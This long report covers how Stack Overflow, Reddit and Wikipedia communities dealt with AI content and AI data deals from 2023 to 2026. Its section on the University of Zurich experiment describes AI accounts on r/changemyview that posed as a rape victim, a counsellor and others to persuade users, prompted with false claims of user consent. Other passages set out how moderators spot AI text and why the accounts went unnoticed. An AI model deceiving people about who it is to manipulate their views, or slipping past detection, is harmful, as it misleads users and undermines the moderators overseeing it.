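There is also no public sign that moderators have voted on whether the company broke its agreement with them. The later disputes over the data dump gave them cause to consider a vote, but the procedure covers only breaches of the moderators' agreement. The company made its commitment to free data in a separate statement, and its promise to ask users' opinions before major changes concerned its internal processes. The vote was the only remedy with any force in the settlement, and it probably did not apply to the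 promises that the company later came close to breaking.

The seven-day review of new policies is harder to judge because it takes place on the moderators' private forum. The company did consult people on smaller matters. Moderators saw the banner's design a couple of weeks before other users did, and staff changed the default notice in response to users' comments.

### The OpenAI deal and the defaced answers

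In May 2024 Stack Overflow gave OpenAI access to its posts through OverflowAPI, a subscription service for AI developers. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, promised "vetted, trusted, and accurate data" in OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow*. In return, Stack Overflow would benefit from OpenAI's expertise, according to TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal*.

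Some contributors tried to remove their work from the site. Ben, a designer at Epic Games, wanted to delete his highest-rated answers, but the site blocks the deletion of popular material, so he replaced the text with a protest message. According to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*, "mods" restored the answers within an hour and suspended his account for seven days. Vumetric's *Stack Overflow suspends user for editing posts in OpenAI protest* (2024) quotes the message Ben received, which accused him of having "removed or defaced content". Other protesters typed gibberish over their answers or changed their display names to say that they no longer fed AI.

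The content licence made both the deal and the restorations possible. Contributors keep their copyright but publish under CC BY-SA, a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial reuse with credit. They cannot withdraw that permission, so the site could lawfully restore Ben's old answers. Tom's Hardware's *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* reached the same conclusion. Protesters appealed to the European right to have personal data erased, but that right would more easily cover an author's name than the text of a technical answer.

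The licence gives AI developers less certainty than it gives the site. OpenAI promised to credit Stack Overflow when ChatGPT drew on its answers, which is feasible when a chatbot looks up a particular post. But when a model has learned from millions of posts, it is usually impossible to trace a sentence it produces to particular contributors. Since the licence already lets anyone reuse the posts, OpenAI was presumably paying less for permission than for fast, orderly access, and perhaps to avoid a dispute with Stack Overflow.

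Reports disagree about who carried out the suspensions. A press story reposted by CCStartup attributed them to the company's staff, but Pietschmann's *Stack Overflow Upset Over Users Deleting Answers After OpenAI Partnership* reproduces the message to suspended users, which was signed "Stack Overflow Moderation Team". Volunteers probably handled at least some of the cases, which would have put them on the company's side against users whose complaint many of them may have shared.

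They had their own reason for taking that side. The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024) reports their position that posts belong to a collective work, which one contributor may remove only in exceptional cases. A guide for the 2023 strike had likewise told strikers to stop working but not to damage anything. Defacing an answer mostly hurts the next programmer with the same problem. It would have deprived OpenAI of little, because the site keeps earlier versions of every post and years of data dumps were already in circulation.

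### What contributors objected to

*Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026), a University of Galway study, examined how contributors received four announcements the company made between April 2023 and July 2025. The researchers read the discussions under each announcement, classified the themes and attitudes in them, and used language models to check their classifications.

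| Announcement | Views | Upvotes minus downvotes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI partnership | 56,117 | −1,065 |
| Google partnership | 25,520 | −459 |
| ChatGPT integration | 23,820 | −216 |
| 2025 developer survey | 13,306 | −131 |

The announcements drew 328 posts. Scholtz and colleagues closely analysed the 81 whose authors had more than 1,000 reputation points, and found five subjects: credit, payment, control over one's own work, trust in the company, and representation in its decisions. Reactions were 98 percent negative on credit, 99 percent on payment, and 84 percent on control. One commenter complained that users were "literally curating Google's data set for free", in a comment with a net score of 107.

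These percentages cover only people who commented on the announcement, and they leave out neutral reactions. Contributors who did not mind the OpenAI deal had little reason to comment. Scholtz and colleagues say their study cannot establish causes across the platform. They also found a spike in edits that moderators reversed around the time of the announcement, which suggests that many others acted as Ben did.

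They recommend giving contributors a way to keep their posts out of AI training. The company could leave those posts out of the data it sells, but it could not stop others from training on them, because the licence already lets everyone use the posts. They also recommend involving contributors before a partnership is final, and the licence is no obstacle to that. The company had promised something similar in 2023 for changes to its software, but not for commercial deals.

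### The data dump moves behind a login

The company's August 2023 commitment to free data excluded companies building large models, which would have to pay. DevClass noted that some users thought this condition incompatible with the licence. The company acted on the condition on 12 July 2024, when Philippe announced that the data dump would no longer go to the Internet Archive. Users would have to log in and download it from their own profile pages.

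Philippe described this as mainly a change of location, but also said openly that it was meant to put commercial pressure on AI developers to "give back to the communities whose data they consume". The first version of the terms required each user to promise to use the files only for non-commercial purposes and not to pass them on without permission. A user called goldPseudo asked how the company could enforce this when CC BY-SA forbids adding restrictions. *Stack Overflow Changes Data Dump Process* (2024) collects that reply and others. The company then softened the terms. Archive Team's *Stack Exchange* records wording under which users confirm that their projects do not include training an LLM, and the company may refuse future downloads to anyone who redistributes the files for that purpose.

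AMtwo, who had switched off the dump in 2023, accused the company of breaking several promises:

- It stopped the old uploads before the new system was ready, although it had said that it would not.
- It took the archive away from an independent host, which the founders had chosen so that the data would stay open.
- It had promised to ask people how they used both the API and the dump, but its survey covered only the API.

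The dump was still free for ordinary users, but the company could withdraw it at any time, so it gave them little protection against the company. Andras Deak, another user, made this point in July 2024, adding that even if people trusted the current managers, their successors could cut off access with no effort. Shog9 noted that people must download the files one site at a time, which takes hundreds of clicks for the whole network, and he doubted that anyone would again have a consistent set.

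Philippe offered to supply a full copy to someone who wanted to keep a backup. A user applied on 8 August 2024. The volunteer who wrote *se-data-dump-transformer*, an archiving program, reported that the applicant was still waiting on 22 May 2025 despite many reminders. The volunteer, who had been a Stack Overflow moderator, resigned during the wait.

Volunteers have kept the archive public anyway by downloading each release and uploading it to the Internet Archive. The licence allows this, and it prevents the company from withdrawing users' answers, just as it prevented Ben from withdrawing his own. Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) is 91.6 gigabytes, and a later community release, *Stack Exchange data dump*, includes data up to the end of March 2026. Someone who gets the files this way never sees the company's condition about LLMs.

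### Fake posts in the archive

In August 2025 a user studying the data dump for the network's database site found two posts that had never appeared on the site. They were a question and answer about "SQL Server 2027", a product that did not exist. Other users soon found a similar pair in the dump of every site they checked, always numbered 1000000001 and 1000000010. The literature site's pair was about a novel called *Moby Trick*, and the cooking site's recommended leaving milk at room temperature for three days.

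The company took a week to explain, in a reply to *Fabricated data in Posts.xml for multiple/all data dumps*, that the posts were a watermark. Berthold, who gave the official answer, wrote, "We were waiting for you all to find it." A second reply said the watermark was meant to guard against large companies using the posts without complying with the licence, and that the company had kept quiet because announcing a security measure weakens it.

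The two explanations cannot both be right. If the company expected users to find the posts quickly, it must also have expected them to publish the discovery on Meta Stack Exchange, where AI developers could read it and filter out the two numbers with one line of code. The invented data was most likely to harm researchers who did not follow the site's discussions and had no reason to expect it.

Users reminded the company that changes to the data dump had helped cause trouble in 2023, and that it had promised to consult them before major changes. The company would have lost nothing by giving notice, even if it did not consider two posts per site a major change, and the secrecy led users to wonder what else it had altered. One user compared the full files of several smaller sites and found no other tampering. According to the volunteers who re-upload the dump, the watermarks began with the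 June 2025 release and appear to be absent from the December release.

### AI answers from the company itself

The company announced OverflowAI, its collection of AI features, in July 2023, while the strikers' representatives were still negotiating. It said the features would draw on users' answers and cite them, with people filling the gaps. Later it tested an Answer Assistant that drafted answers for sites on the network. Users' response on Meta Stack Exchange was largely negative, according to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*, which also warned that AI systems might learn from one another's output. When a company blog post in October 2024 discussed using AI to write, review and flag posts, a user pointed out that nearly every site banned AI-written posts and that the network already penalised people who reviewed posts without reading them.

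Contributors thought it contradictory that they could lose their accounts for posting the kind of text the company wanted to generate. The company could fairly answer that it would label its own AI answers and have people check them, whereas the ban deals with unlabeled text that someone pasted in unread. But the checking would fall to the same volunteers who had said in 2022 that they could not keep up.

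By 2026 the company was placing some AI-generated content on a separate site, a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI programs share solutions and verify one another's. The volunteers' ban on such content can therefore stay in force on Stack Overflow without blocking the new site.

### From 207,000 questions a month to fewer than 1,000

Anyone can count Stack Overflow's questions with the Data Explorer. The figures below come from PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), which used counts from early August 2026, and KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), which used counts from late October.

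| Month | PPC Land | KIberblick |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,175 |
| September 2026 | | 969 |

By 24 October the site had received another 808 questions, a pace of just over 1,000 for the month. In March 2026 a commenter on starball's answer to *Do you agree with Gergely that "Stack Overflow is almost dead"?* counted fewer than three new JavaScript questions a day, compared with 450 four years earlier.

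The query omits deleted questions, so a month's total shrinks as users and moderators remove posts. The count for July 2026 fell from 1,442 to 1,304, the figure in 虎嗅网's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), and then to 1,175. The true fall since 2014 is probably steeper than the table suggests because older months have had more time to lose questions. The counts for December 2025 and June 2026 rose between August and October, which deletion cannot explain, so one of the two sources may have those months wrong. PPC Land reports that Wikipedia's article on the site gives a 78 percent fall over the year to December 2025, which implies roughly 3,900 questions and matches neither source. On any of these figures, monthly questions have fallen by more than 98 percent since the peak.

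The query also leaves out reading, answering and editing. The site holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, and people may keep consulting them long after they stop adding new ones.

### Why people stopped asking

Many programmers blame Stack Overflow's decline on the way it treated newcomers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the decline to around 2014, when moderators became more efficient at closing questions. PPC Land reports that in one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49 percent met an obstacle such as closure, an unexplained negative score or no reply. Monthly questions fell by almost half between the peak and ChatGPT's release, a drop of about 98,000 out of a total decline of 206,000.

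Strict closing cannot have caused all of that early loss. As the archive grew, more people would have found their question already answered, which was the purpose of closing duplicates. The decline was also slow and uneven. Users asked 1.86 million questions in 2020, more than in 2019, and the number of new questions took more than eight years to fall by half. It then fell another 99 percent in less than four years, with no comparable change in how moderators closed questions.

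AI assistants explain the second fall much better. They answer in seconds and don't mark questions as duplicates. With assistants built into code editors, programmers also don't have to describe a problem to strangers. The two explanations reinforce each other, since people who had found the site unfriendly had the most reason to leave once there was an alternative.

The company's conduct probably had little to do with the fall in questions, because most people who ask one never read Meta Stack Exchange. The yearly total fell 41 percent in 2023 (the year of the strike), 49 percent in 2024 (the year of the OpenAI deal) and 73 percent in 2025, when the main quarrel was over two fake posts in a bulk download. The company's conduct more likely influenced the people who answer questions and review posts. Amir (2026) reported in *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities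 amidst silent 'knowledge reset'* that they were leaving too.

### The company's reply, and what moderators now control

On 29 October 2026 the company's senior vice president of community responded to claims that the site was dead in a blog post titled "The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated". Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the post at length. In the company's latest survey of developers, 64 percent said they visited the site less often for simple questions, but respondents also reported asking harder questions and using the site to check AI answers. The vice president added that the public site is only one part of a company that sells knowledge software to businesses and "human-validated content" to AI developers.

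This is plausible as a statement about the company. According to a user in the discussion of the fake posts, Stack Overflow's owner, Prosus, has reported cutting the company's annual loss by $65 million, to $33 million. The reply is less convincing about where new knowledge will come from. Even if every question asked in September 2026 was hard, there were only 969. With so few new questions, the archive will describe increasingly outdated tools, and AI developers will have less reason to pay for updates.

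The moderators' position has also changed. In early 2023, by the company's estimate, Stack Overflow was receiving about 700 AI-generated answers a week. In September 2026, it received about 226 new questions a week. People can still post AI answers under old questions, but the influx that made the ban necessary has mostly ended, because people who want an AI's answer now ask the AI. The company therefore gives up little by respecting moderators' right to remove such answers. Doing so may even help sales, since the company could hardly advertise its content as human-validated if the site were full of unmarked AI text.

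The right is worth less as a bargaining tool. In June 2023 a stoppage filled Stack Overflow's queues at once. Now that moderators handle 32 new questions a day, the effects of a stoppage would take much longer to notice. Moderators still protect the archive, which spam, vandalism or false answers could spoil for readers and customers. That gives them some leverage, but the company could probably manage more of this work without them, because noticing that someone has replaced an old answer with "hhhhh" takes far less expertise than judging whether a new answer is correct.

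### Codidact and the people who stayed

Some contributors left for sites they could run themselves. Wu and colleagues report that users kept moving after the strike to Codidact and TopAnswers, two small question-and-answer networks that former Stack Exchange users founded after the Cellio affair of 2019. Codidact is a non-profit, and its communities have more say in their rules, so it offers much of what the strikers had asked for.

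There seems to be no reliable count of how many people moved, but neither site came close to replacing Stack Overflow. They could import its old posts but not its readers. People who answer questions to help strangers prefer a site with many readers, and people who ask questions go where they expect experts to answer, so neither group had much reason to move before the other. Many contributors would also have lost reputation points and elected positions by moving.

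Rival volunteer sites gained little from the thousands of dissatisfied users who left Stack Overflow, because the people asking questions went to AI assistants, where beginners got faster and more patient replies than volunteers could offer. A contributor who moved to Codidact in 2024 would have found better terms than on Stack Overflow but even fewer questions to answer.

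## Reddit moderators' own AI rules and the covert persuasion experiment, 2023 to 2026

Reddit lets each subreddit decide whether members may post AI-generated content, whereas Stack Overflow bans AI-generated answers across the whole site. By late 2024 subreddits had written more than 4,000 rules on AI-generated content. Some banned it outright, and others required only a label. Because subreddits could set their own rules, Reddit's moderators never had to strike for the right to remove AI-generated posts, but they had no agreed list of signs for identifying them. In 2025 the moderators of one large subreddit learned that AI accounts had been arguing with its members for months.

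### What moderators objected to

Lloyd and colleagues recruited most of their fifteen interviewees by working down a list of subreddits, starting with the largest, and writing to the moderators of 60 that seemed to restrict AI. Together, the interviewees moderated more than 100 subreddits. Because the researchers mostly sought out moderators of subreddits that seemed to restrict AI, the interviews can be used to understand why moderators object to AI-generated content, but not to estimate how many do.

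Nine of the fifteen moderators complained about the quality of AI-generated content. A moderator of AskHistorians called AI answers "truthy-seeming" because invented citations made them look well researched. Others found the answers vague, repetitive or irrelevant, and thought they discouraged people who wanted to write their own.

Ten moderators worried about what AI would do to relations between members. On r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue against their opinions, a moderator asked how anyone could change the view of a person who had posted ChatGPT's view instead of their own. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts said that the subreddit existed to let writers practise, and that handing the prompt to a chatbot gave them no practice. On r/Zelda, a subreddit about a video game series, members had the same argument over AI art in one comment section after another. Lloyd and colleagues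 expect better models to weaken the complaints about accuracy and style. Better models don't help someone who came to read what another person wrote, although people may eventually come to see AI the way they see a spellchecker.

Eight moderators raised the third concern, that AI made existing abuse harder to control. A moderator of r/news described accounts that had built up karma with automated comments and then tried to sway a story. On r/CryptoCurrency, promoters posted AI-written "research" about a coin, which readers could mistake for the work of an ordinary user. AskHistorians once had to ask Reddit's staff for help against a wave of bots using ChatGPT.

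### The signs they used and the work it took

Twelve moderators looked for patterns in the wording. Six checked the account's history for signs such as a sudden change in prose style. Four noticed when a post did not sound like their subreddit, and four relied on their knowledge of the subject. A moderator of r/museum, an art subreddit, said that an unknown 16th-century French academic painter was not going to suddenly turn up. Lloyd and colleagues left the more specific signs out of their paper to avoid helping people evade detection.

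Six moderators also pasted suspicious posts into AI detectors, though few trusted the results. One detector that r/WritingPrompts tried flagged every poem.

Enforcement takes time, partly because AI posts tend to be long and moderators have to read them to the end. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, said that the team might watch an account before banning it, for fear of punishing someone who had not used AI. Seven interviewees thought that AI posts had become less common since their subreddits adopted rules, but nobody checked this independently, and moderators may have noticed fewer AI posts because people were hiding their use of AI better.

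Most of the fifteen were confident in their methods and did not seem aware that these could be biased. The risk of bias was clearer by 2026. On AskHistorians, Gilbert increasingly sees members accuse one another of using AI. The accused are often people learning English, especially from former Commonwealth countries, or people with disabilities. One was a famous historian who had taken part for years. The moderators remove all such public accusations, which gives them another kind of comment to look for.

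### How many subreddits have a rule

In *AI Rules?*, the same group (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) measured how common AI rules were. They collected the published rules of more than 300,000 public subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024. They used a language model to identify the rules on AI, after checking its labels against their own, and compared the 227,737 English-language subreddits that appeared in both collections.

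| | With an AI rule, July 2023 | With an AI rule, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All 227,737 subreddits | 1,348 (0.6%) | 2,808 (1.2%) |
| The largest 1% | 192 (8.4%) | 390 (17.1%) |

The number of subreddits with an AI rule doubled in 16 months, while the number with any rules grew by only 8 percent. The share of all subreddits with an AI rule is small partly because more than two-thirds publish no rules, and many of those have fewer than a hundred subscribers. Among subreddits that did publish rules, 3.9 percent had one on AI by the end of 2024. That figure probably undercounts the subreddits that restrict AI content, since some moderators interviewed in 2023 removed AI posts under general rules, such as a ban on plagiarism.

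Subreddits about art or celebrities made up nearly a third of those with AI rules, but only 6 percent of those with other rules. Almost half of the AI rules concerned images, so the count is less useful for understanding the text that worried r/news and AskHistorians. About 55 percent of the rules banned AI outright, 24 percent banned it with exceptions, and 18 percent called for disclosure. A flat ban is easier to write than a policy with exceptions, and moderators don't have to argue about how much AI help to allow.

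Subreddits where people support one another through difficulties were less likely than others to have an AI rule. In the interview study, Lloyd and colleagues warn against reading this as indifference, because such communities depend on members believing they are talking to a real person.

### Communities that accept some AI

Several moderators had tried something milder than a ban. After members of r/museum protested against AI images, the moderators banned the images for a while and then gradually allowed them again, which set off a protest from the other side. r/CryptoCurrency allowed partly AI-written posts if the author disclosed the AI use. Too many authors didn't disclose it, quality fell, and the community voted for a ban. Other subreddits, such as r/aiArt, are devoted to AI work.

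Some communities accept AI as a writing aid. A moderator of r/changemyview had no objection to a post that was in the author's own words but "juiced up by ChatGPT". A moderator of r/AskHistorians thought it would be perfectly acceptable for an expert on German history to write an answer in German and have ChatGPT translate it. Stack Overflow's ban, as written, would prohibit both.

r/Suboxone, a subreddit about a medicine for opioid addiction, tolerates AI use and has a rule encouraging members to disclose it. Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, examined how well AI-written support would suit r/Suboxone and four similar subreddits. They had GPT-4 write replies to 17,341 requests for support from 2018 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and did not study AI comments that members had posted. A second model judged the replies against the communities' norms, which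 the researchers had gathered from written rules, comments that members had upvoted or downvoted, and earlier studies.

About 85 percent of GPT-4's replies avoided overloading the reader with information, and 60 percent offered reassurance. But 35 percent broke the norm against telling people what to do, and 40 percent gave support that did not fit what the person needed. Specialists who read the replies also found problems in some that followed the norms, such as too much or too little validation for someone in distress. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may well do better on these measures, but they will still have trouble with the norm that people offering support should share their own experience. A model has no experience of withdrawal, so it can only leave that part out or make it up.

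### The experiment on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, where people award a "delta" to any reply that shifts their view. The accounts invented personal experiences, and the researchers did not tell members, moderators or Reddit about the experiment. The subreddit had about 3.8 million subscribers and did not allow undisclosed AI-generated content, as Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post.

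They described the method in a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025):

1. A model filtered out posts that nobody could answer without knowing about events after 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions.
3. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies to the post.
4. Another model compared the candidates in a knockout tournament and chose a winner.
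5. An account posted the winning reply after a random delay, typically about a quarter of an hour. A researcher reviewed the replies for harmful content.

The three conditions differed in what the models had to work with.

| Condition | What the model had | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post itself | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post, plus the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from the author's last 100 posts and comments | 18% | 13–25% |
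| Community style | The post, after training on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. The average for all human commenters is easy to beat because it includes hastily written comments, while each AI comment had been chosen over 15 others. The draft therefore also compares the accounts with individual users. The personalised comments did better than 98 percent of the users the researchers counted as experts, who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

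The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped those that were later deleted, which left 478. If the three groups were about the same size, the result rests on roughly 70 deltas, each of which shows only that someone was willing to concede a point that day. People who leave their posts up may also be more willing to award a delta, and the draft does not say whether the figure for humans also excludes deleted posts.

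Personalisation made no detectable difference, since 17 and 18 percent are well within each other's margins of error. To personalise the comments, the researchers had profiled people by ethnicity and politics without asking them, which was one of the things members later found most offensive.

The draft does not mention that the accounts invented identities, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. After the experiment became public, Reddit let the moderators release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts, in *How Far Did They Go?*. The accounts claimed an identity in 43 percent of these comments and appealed to personal experience in 65 percent. The experiment therefore measured how persuasive models are when they are allowed to lie about who they are. Nobody can tell from the released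 comments how much the lies helped, because the comments are not labelled by condition and the study had no group of honest accounts.

### The complaint and the responses

Logan MacGregor, who had just become a moderator of r/changemyview, opened the team's inbox early on 17 March 2025 and found a message from the researchers explaining what they had done. MacGregor told the podcast Community Signal that the team first wondered whether the message was real. The researchers answered questions readily and gave the moderators their ethics documents and a list of accounts. The moderators, who decide nearly everything by consensus, took about a week to agree on a complaint to the university. MacGregor thought the two most important demands were an apology and a promise not to publish, because a paper in a prominent journal would encourage other researchers to use the community as a "sandbox".

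The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block the paper. It considered the risks minimal and replied that "suppressing publication is not proportionate to the importance of the insights". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) includes that reply and the researchers' defence. The researchers admitted breaking the subreddit's rules and apologised, but argued that the subject's importance justified this and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible.

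The researchers were right that people who know they are arguing with a machine will argue differently. But they could have asked the moderators beforehand for permission to run covert accounts, as a Retraction Watch reader pointed out. The moderators had helped researchers many times and kept a list of the studies. They would probably have refused this one, but that was not a good reason not to ask. The moderators also noted that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the subreddit's discussions to test how persuasive its models were. That kind of test deceives nobody, though it cannot show whether the person who wrote the post would have changed their mind.

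The researchers also gave their models false information about consent. Their instructions stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, but no user had done so. The researchers evidently expected the models to be less likely to comply without that assurance.

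The moderators told their members about the experiment on 26 April, and most of the replies were furious. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the university then said the results would not be published. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* reported that the university also promised stricter reviews and that the researchers had not followed the ethics committee's recommendations. MacGregor blamed the system more than the researchers, because the committee had no power to stop them. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported that the researchers apologised again and promised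 not to publish or use the data any further.

Publicity soon won the moderators both of their main demands, after a month of private correspondence had failed to. Reddit's support helped. During the 2023 blackout, the company had threatened to replace moderators who cost it money, but in this dispute the moderators were defending the claim that Reddit's conversations are human, which the company also makes to advertisers and to the AI developers who license its data.

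### Why nobody reported the accounts

According to the draft, members of r/changemyview "never raised concerns" that the comments might be AI-generated, but this is true only of what they said openly. Before becoming a moderator, MacGregor had noticed one of the accounts, concluded that it was a bot, and guessed that a foreign government was running it. MacGregor did not report it and later felt guilty. Other members may also have kept suspicions to themselves.

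Reporting one of the experiment's comments to the moderators might not have achieved much. MacGregor put the total at 1,700 comments over four months, or about 14 a day. The subreddit receives tens of thousands of comments daily, so at most about one in 700 came from the experiment, and the moderators already had such a long queue of reported comments that they were recruiting. The two r/changemyview moderators whom Lloyd and colleagues had interviewed in 2023 both rated their concern about AI as low. One of them looked for posts that differed from the same user's other comments. That works on a person who occasionally pastes in a chatbot's answer, but not on an account that has only ever posted AI text, because it has no human-written comments for comparison.

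This does not contradict Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer's study, in which experienced readers recognised AI articles almost perfectly. Those readers knew that some of the articles were AI-generated, and their only task was to judge them. Members of r/changemyview were there to argue about topics such as politics, not to identify AI-generated text.

Reddit's automated filters did better at catching the accounts. According to MacGregor, the researchers created about 31 accounts, but the filters hid many of them from other users and only 13 got through. The filters may have reacted to the accounts' behavior rather than their writing. Jaidka and Ahmed found patterns in the writing too. Half of the comments were between 200 and 256 words long, and the accounts disagreed more and cited outside sources more than human commenters did. A program that compares hundreds of comments could detect these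 patterns, but a volunteer reading one comment at a time in a busy queue almost certainly would not.

The case also casts some doubt on estimates of how much AI text Reddit contains. Gilbert puts the share at about 5 percent, compared with as much as 40 percent on LinkedIn, and credits volunteer moderators for the difference. They surely deserve some credit, but any such estimate depends on recognising AI text, and the comments in this experiment went unrecognised until the researchers disclosed them.

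### Name tags for bots and checks for humans

In May 2025, soon after the experiment became public, Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, wrote that AI was the worry he heard most often from users and moderators. The company's main response came on 25 March 2026 in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes its four parts:

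- Permitted bots carry an "App" label. It has appeared on their profiles since 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).
- Reddit goes on removing harmful bots and spam accounts, at an average of 100,000 a day.
- An account that behaves suspiciously may have to show that a person is behind it. If it fails, Reddit may restrict it.
- Users get easier ways to report bots, and Reddit's systems also take note when people call an account a bot in the comments.

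Huffman promised that human verification checks would be rare and would not reveal anyone's name to Reddit. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes him as wanting to preserve "the anonymity that makes Reddit unique". The lightest check is a passkey, which requires someone to unlock a phone or touch a security key. A stricter check uses an outside service such as World ID, which uses a biometric scan to establish that each person is unique. Reddit wants to ask for government documents only where the law requires it.

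These checks might not have stopped the Zurich experiment. A researcher was reviewing the comments and could have unlocked a phone whenever Reddit asked. One person can also use the same passkey for several accounts without Reddit knowing. A service that allows each person to register only once would have made it much harder to run 31 accounts, but users resist this kind of check most. Several users said they would leave if Reddit made identity checks compulsory. Others feared that Reddit would mistake them for bots, or that opponents would report them as bots to silence them.

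Moderators had more practical complaints. Reddit had begun letting users hide their posting history, and some moderators said that bot farms were using this to conceal coordinated accounts. One moderator suggested that only accounts at least a year old should be able to hide their history, which would make bots more expensive to run. Moderators who use a script for routine chores but post everything else by hand could also get the new label. Many users, however, welcomed the bot labels.

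Huffman deliberately left AI-written text out of the policy. He called it "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)" and said that Reddit would focus on whether an account has a person behind it, while communities could still set their own standards. So the company checks accounts, which it can do with technical data that moderators never see. Volunteers still judge the writing, and there is still no dependable test for that.

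### AI that enforces the rules

Reddit has started offering moderators its own AI to help enforce their rules. Its older tool, Automoderator, mostly searches for words and patterns that moderators specify. Rules Hub, which the company presented in August 2026, uses language models to judge whether a post goes against the intent of a subreddit's rule. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) reports that more than 700 communities had tested it and that Reddit planned a wider release later in the year. Moderators can leave Rules Hub off, have it flag posts for review, or let it remove posts automatically.

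Lloyd and colleagues had recommended that platforms let communities opt out of generative AI features, and communities can opt out of this feature. It could also spare moderators some of the reading they complained about in 2023. It is likely to help most with rules on things like relevance or civility, where the evidence is in the post. A language model enforcing a rule against AI-generated text has the same difficulty as any other AI detector. If moderators let it remove posts automatically, a wrongly suspected author will lose a post before any person has read it.

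Asked whether they were happy for AI to moderate their posts, 77 percent of the readers who voted in the poll on Horne's article answered "Hell no." Only 35 people voted, and they had chosen to read an article about the subject. Many communities took part in the tests, which suggests that a fair number of moderators were at least curious.

The company also uses AI against people who post AI-written advertising disguised as ordinary opinion, a problem r/CryptoCurrency had in 2023. Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) notes that chatbots cite Reddit more than almost any other source. Marketers have a new reason to plant recommendations there, since a chatbot may repeat them to people who never open Reddit.

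### The ban on r/opensource

Some moderators have preferred stricter rules to better tools. In October 2026 the moderators of r/opensource, where developers share software whose code anyone may read and reuse, barred AI projects. Zorz (2026) reports in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* that they also added rules excluding people who maintain a project alone and people who do not write in English. *Reddit Open Source Forum Bans AI And Demands Users Speak English* (Velasco, 2026) describes the ban as drastic action against AI-coded projects.

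Rules like these appeal to an overworked team because they are easy to apply. A moderator can quickly see how many people work on a project and what language a post is in, but would need hours with the code to judge whether a model wrote it, and might still be wrong. But neither fact is good evidence of AI use. Many respectable open-source projects have a single maintainer, and a developer with poor English who wants to comply may well use a chatbot to translate their post.

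## Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text, 2023 to 2026

English Wikipedia's editors took more than three years to persuade each other to adopt a ban like the one Stack Overflow's moderators announced within days of ChatGPT's release. The Wikimedia Foundation leaves content rules to the editors, so they did not have to strike for the right to make one.

### Why nobody had to strike

Stack Exchange's moderators stopped work in 2023 because the company had privately told them to stop acting on most suspected AI answers. Wikipedia's administrators enforce what editors decide in a request for comment (RfC) and take no such orders from the Wikimedia Foundation. The Foundation did not respond when Information Age asked about the eventual ban. Wikimedia Australia, a national group that supports editors, said it does not develop or enforce editorial policy and would mention the new rule in its training.

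The Foundation also had little reason to object. It sells no advertising, so many extra pages would bring it costs but no income. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports that, under its AI strategy for 2025 to 2028, the Foundation aims to keep poor AI text out of Wikipedia, although it recommends AI to editors for research, finding errors and fighting vandalism. Editors and the Foundation clashed in 2025 over AI-written article summaries, but those were a software feature, and the Foundation controls such features.

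Making rules by consensus is slow, however. Stack Overflow's moderators could announce a temporary ban and work out the details later. A Wikipedia proposal needs broad support among the editors who discuss it, and if they can't agree on the wording, the old rules stay in place.

### The drafts that failed

Some experienced editors liked the new technology at first. Richard Knipel used ChatGPT to draft an article called "Artwork title" on 6 December 2022, less than a week after the chatbot's release, and the article still exists. Another editor got a decent overview of "weaponized incompetence" from ChatGPT, but the citations were invented. Thomas (2023), in *Wikipedia and Large Language Models*, argued that LLMs could proofread articles, outline new ones and produce the markup editors use to write pages.

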